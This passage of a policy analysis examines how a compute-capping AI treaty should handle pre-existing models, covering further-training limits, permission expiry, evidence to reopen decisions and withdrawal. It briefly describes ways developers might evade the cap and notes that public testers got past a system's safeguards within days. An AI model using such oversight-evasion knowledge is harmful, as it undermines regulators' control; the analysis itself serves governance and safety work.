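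Neither reading prevents the developer from using the half-trained weights. They would already form a working model, though probably a weaker one than a run planned to end there would have produced with the same compute. Training them would also have used as much compute as the largest training run on public record. A treaty could prevent this by counting a model as existing only once its developer has finished training it, registered its hash and released it. The half-trained weights would then go into storage alongside the unreleased model.

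Stopping the run would waste roughly $1 billion of chip time at ordinary rental prices, but the developer started the run fourteen months after the announcement. Letting it finish would create a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

Drafters should watch for companies that apply to resume stopped training runs as "safety" or "medical" projects, because a determined developer would try the MIRI draft's exceptions for such work first.

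### Further training and research use

The MIRI limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training affects the five models very differently. It is 0.1% of the compute already spent on the public model, 2.5% for the open model and 20% for the small one. The limit applies to the small model because that model predates the treaty, even though its developer could lawfully train a new model from scratch with ten times as much compute. This is defensible, though it looks odd, because the small model starts with abilities derived from a much larger one.

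A FLOP limit can miss a change that uses little compute but makes a model much more capable. The EU's test of "significant changes" could catch it, but "significant" is open to the kind of dispute that American power companies had over major modifications to their boilers. The treaty could make the change measurable by having evaluators record each model's scores on a set of tests when its owner registers it. If a later version beat those scores by more than an agreed margin, it would count as a new model and lose its permission. The tests should include some that companies never see, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, so that developers can't tune their models to them.

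The treaty also has to cover modified copies. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that the EU's grace period covers both the original and the modified version if both reached the market before August 2025, and neither if both came after. For a treaty, the important case is an old model that somebody modifies after the cut-off date. The simplest rule is that a modified version keeps the original's permission if all further training stays within the FLOP limit and its scores stay within the margin. Websites that host variants of the open model could check both conditions for popular variants, but nobody could check every private copy.

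If registered models kept getting better while their owners reported hardly any training, either the reports would be false or the limit would be too loose.

Because an old model may speed up AI research, its permission should cover ordinary use but not research the treaty prohibits. Article VIII of the MIRI draft forbids parties from helping prohibited research by "providing controlled tools or chips", but does not define a controlled tool. The treaty could list above-cap models as controlled tools to fill that gap. If a customer then used the public model for banned research, the government that allowed the company to supply it would also be in breach. The small model should go on the list if evaluators find that it substantially helps with such research.

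Audits of the logs would reveal some misuse, and the rest might show up in new models. If models trained within the cap improved faster than permitted research could explain, somebody might be using old models to improve them. Article XIII of the MIRI draft provides for tests of new models, which would help inspectors notice unexplained improvement.

### When the permission runs out

An exemption without an end date tends to last, as America's coal plants showed. Risk also adds up over time. Lifland and colleagues suggest that governments might one day require each company to keep its existential risk below, say, 1% a month. They offer this as an illustration, in a scheme for pacing development. A company that stayed exactly at that limit for five years would have run a total risk of:

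1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%

Keeping the total risk over five years below 1% would require limiting it to about 0.017% a month. No current test can measure a risk that small. The practical alternative is to grant permission for a limited time, then reassess with better tests.

Finke recommends that a treaty capping compute should end after five years, with a possible two-year extension if the parties can't agree on the conditions for relaxing it. The five-year limit could instead apply to the permission for existing models, while the cap stays in force. The public model's permission would then end on 1 July 2033 unless renewed.

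Finke also points out that a fixed date is weak because interested parties know exactly when to lobby. The owner of a popular model would have five years to prepare and could recruit millions of customers to its cause. Governments often settle such matters at the last moment. The EU moved its high-risk deadline six days before it was due, and the United States and Russia extended the New START arms treaty less than a month before it was due to expire.

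Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can adopt a decision only if the United States and China agree, so the terms need to cover what happens when they don't. If permission lapses unless the Council renews it, either country can end it. China could force the shutdown of an American model used by millions because of an unrelated dispute. If permission continues unless the Council revokes it, the United States could keep the same model in use after evaluators had found it dangerous.

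A better arrangement would let the technical body renew a permission when a model passes current tests, and let the Council overturn that decision only if both countries agree. The MIRI draft gives each country a veto over the technical body, so drafters would have to make an exception to the veto for renewals. If the two governments insist on their vetoes, letting the permission lapse is the safer default for a model that could cause a catastrophe. But hospitals and other users would need a transition period of perhaps a year to move to something else.

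Drafters could instead set a retirement date that nobody can extend. This suits a treaty that allows research. The public model used 100 times the permitted compute, and by the earlier estimates capped models would probably catch up with it in two to four years if research continued freely, so users would lose little if it were retired in 2033. A renewable permission is better if the treaty restricts research. If research stopped altogether, users would have no substitute in 2033, and retirement would be a lasting loss.

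An early sign of trouble would be customers signing contracts that run past an old model's expiry date, because they would be counting on renewal. Another would be the technical body renewing every model at once without testing any.

### Evidence that would reopen the question

Suppose that in 2030, three years before the public model's permission expires, researchers discover a way of prompting the model that enables a novice to make a dangerous pathogen. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could do little about it.

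Article XIII lets it test models "created via declared training or post-training" within the treaty's limits. The public model is older than the treaty, so it falls outside the article unless its owner has since trained it further in a declared run. Developers must declare only runs above 10²² FLOP, so an owner who kept further training below that figure could avoid the tests. MIRI summarises the article as a power to test new models in order to update the training thresholds.

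Scher and colleagues foresaw the problem, mentioning in their notes on the article that a new prompting method might make an old AI perform much better on some critical test. But the response they describe is to adjust the limits on training, chips and research, which would not stop the public model from answering questions. The article also lets the technical body's director publish detailed findings if doing so might reduce the chance of human extinction. Publication would put pressure on the company that owns the model, but would not oblige it to do anything.

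The draft's other articles don't fill the gap.

| Article | What it allows | Why it probably doesn't reach the public model |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bans deploying superintelligence | The model can help make a pathogen but is far from superintelligent |
| II | Lets the technical body extend the list of "dangerous AI activities" | The term covers only activities that make superintelligence more likely |
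| VII | Shuts down chips that inspectors can't verify | Inspectors can verify that the chips are only running an old model |
| XI | Lets the Council restrict a country's AI activities after a violation | Running the model isn't a violation |
| XIV | Lets the Council amend the treaty | It could reach the model, but only if both the United States and China agree |

So the draft would have to be amended to cover an old model later found dangerous. The Council could do this quickly, because amendments take effect as soon as its members agree. If either country refused, the other parties could still recommend an amendment, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. They could also raise the matter at a review conference, which meets every three years.

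Article XV, on leaving the treaty, is much stricter. A country that withdraws must cooperate in ensuring that it can't deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". Scher and colleagues had suitable wording for stopping the use of above-cap models, but applied it only to countries that leave.

A drafter could close the gap by giving the technical body two powers. It should be able to test any registered model at any time, and to suspend a model's use on specified evidence until evaluators clear the model or the United States and China both agree to lift the suspension. The EU has something similar. According to PPC Land, the Commission can request information, evaluate models, require measures to reduce risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall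 a model. European law can therefore remove a general-purpose model for being dangerous, even though it has no cap.

The parties should agree in advance on what evidence would count. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that tests for dangerous abilities are easier to interpret when a model does badly. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti recommends deciding what result would convince policymakers, then designing a test that could produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help. A treaty annex could list several such results.

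Miotti and a co-author would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. That seems right when a permission comes up for renewal, because the owner has had five years to collect the evidence. Suspending a permission mid-term should require evaluators to provide evidence, but a well-supported warning should be enough. Permanent withdrawal should require more.

Incidents are a less reliable trigger than tests. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A clause that reopened the question after any incident would be triggered about once a day. The treaty should count only severe incidents, such as deaths or damage to a power grid, and even these should lead to an investigation before a suspension, because it is often unclear whether the model, its user or its owner is to blame. Finke also warns that someone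 who wanted to keep restrictions in place could stage incidents, and a company could do the same to get a rival's model suspended.

Good test results also go out of date. Finke describes a system whose safeguards held up fairly well through about 3,000 hours of testing, in which no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Evaluators should therefore repeat their tests every year, and again whenever someone publishes a better way to get past safeguards or draw out hidden abilities.

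For the open model, reopening the question would achieve less, because private copies would survive any order to stop offering it.

The clause would be too weak if evaluators never suspended a model despite years of serious incidents. It would be too sensitive if they suspended popular models every few months and then cleared them, and governments would soon start ignoring the suspension orders.

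### The five models compared

In the table, conditional permission includes all the terms suggested above, with 1 January 2027 as the cut-off date. Unconditional permission covers every model that exists when the treaty takes effect, with no limits on use or further training.

| Model | Unconditional permission | Conditional permission | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | Anyone may use it and train it further | Websites may offer it and lightly modified versions, unless evaluators find it dangerous | Websites remove it, but private copies survive |
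| Public model | The owner may sell it, improve it and use it for AI research | It stays on sale until July 2033, with limits on training and research use, and the owner may seek renewal | The service ends in July 2028, and the weights go into storage |
| Unreleased model | The owner may launch it at any time | It goes into storage, and only evaluators may run it | It goes into storage |
| Unfinished model | The owner may use the half-trained weights, and will argue that it may finish the run | The run stops, and the weights go into storage | The run stops, and the weights go into storage |
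| Small model | It stays in use without limits | It stays in use, with limits on further training and, if evaluators find it useful for banned research, on research use | It stays in use, unless the treaty counts its teacher's compute |

Conditional permission and withdrawal have nearly the same effect on the two largest models, which nobody outside their companies has used. They differ mainly in their effect on the public model. A government that favours withdrawal could therefore get much of what it wants by insisting on an early cut-off date and a release rule, without taking away anything the public already uses.

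Withdrawing the public model would be less effective than it looks, because many of its customers would probably switch to the small model, which has some of the same abilities and would remain legal with no expiry date. Aguirre's method of counting would prevent this by adding the public model's 10²⁶ FLOP to the small model's total. But many recent models have learned partly from text that other models wrote, often because that text was on the web rather than because a developer chose to train on it. A treaty that adopted Aguirre's method would have to limit it to deliberate distillation, or it could force the withdrawal of most of the world's small models.
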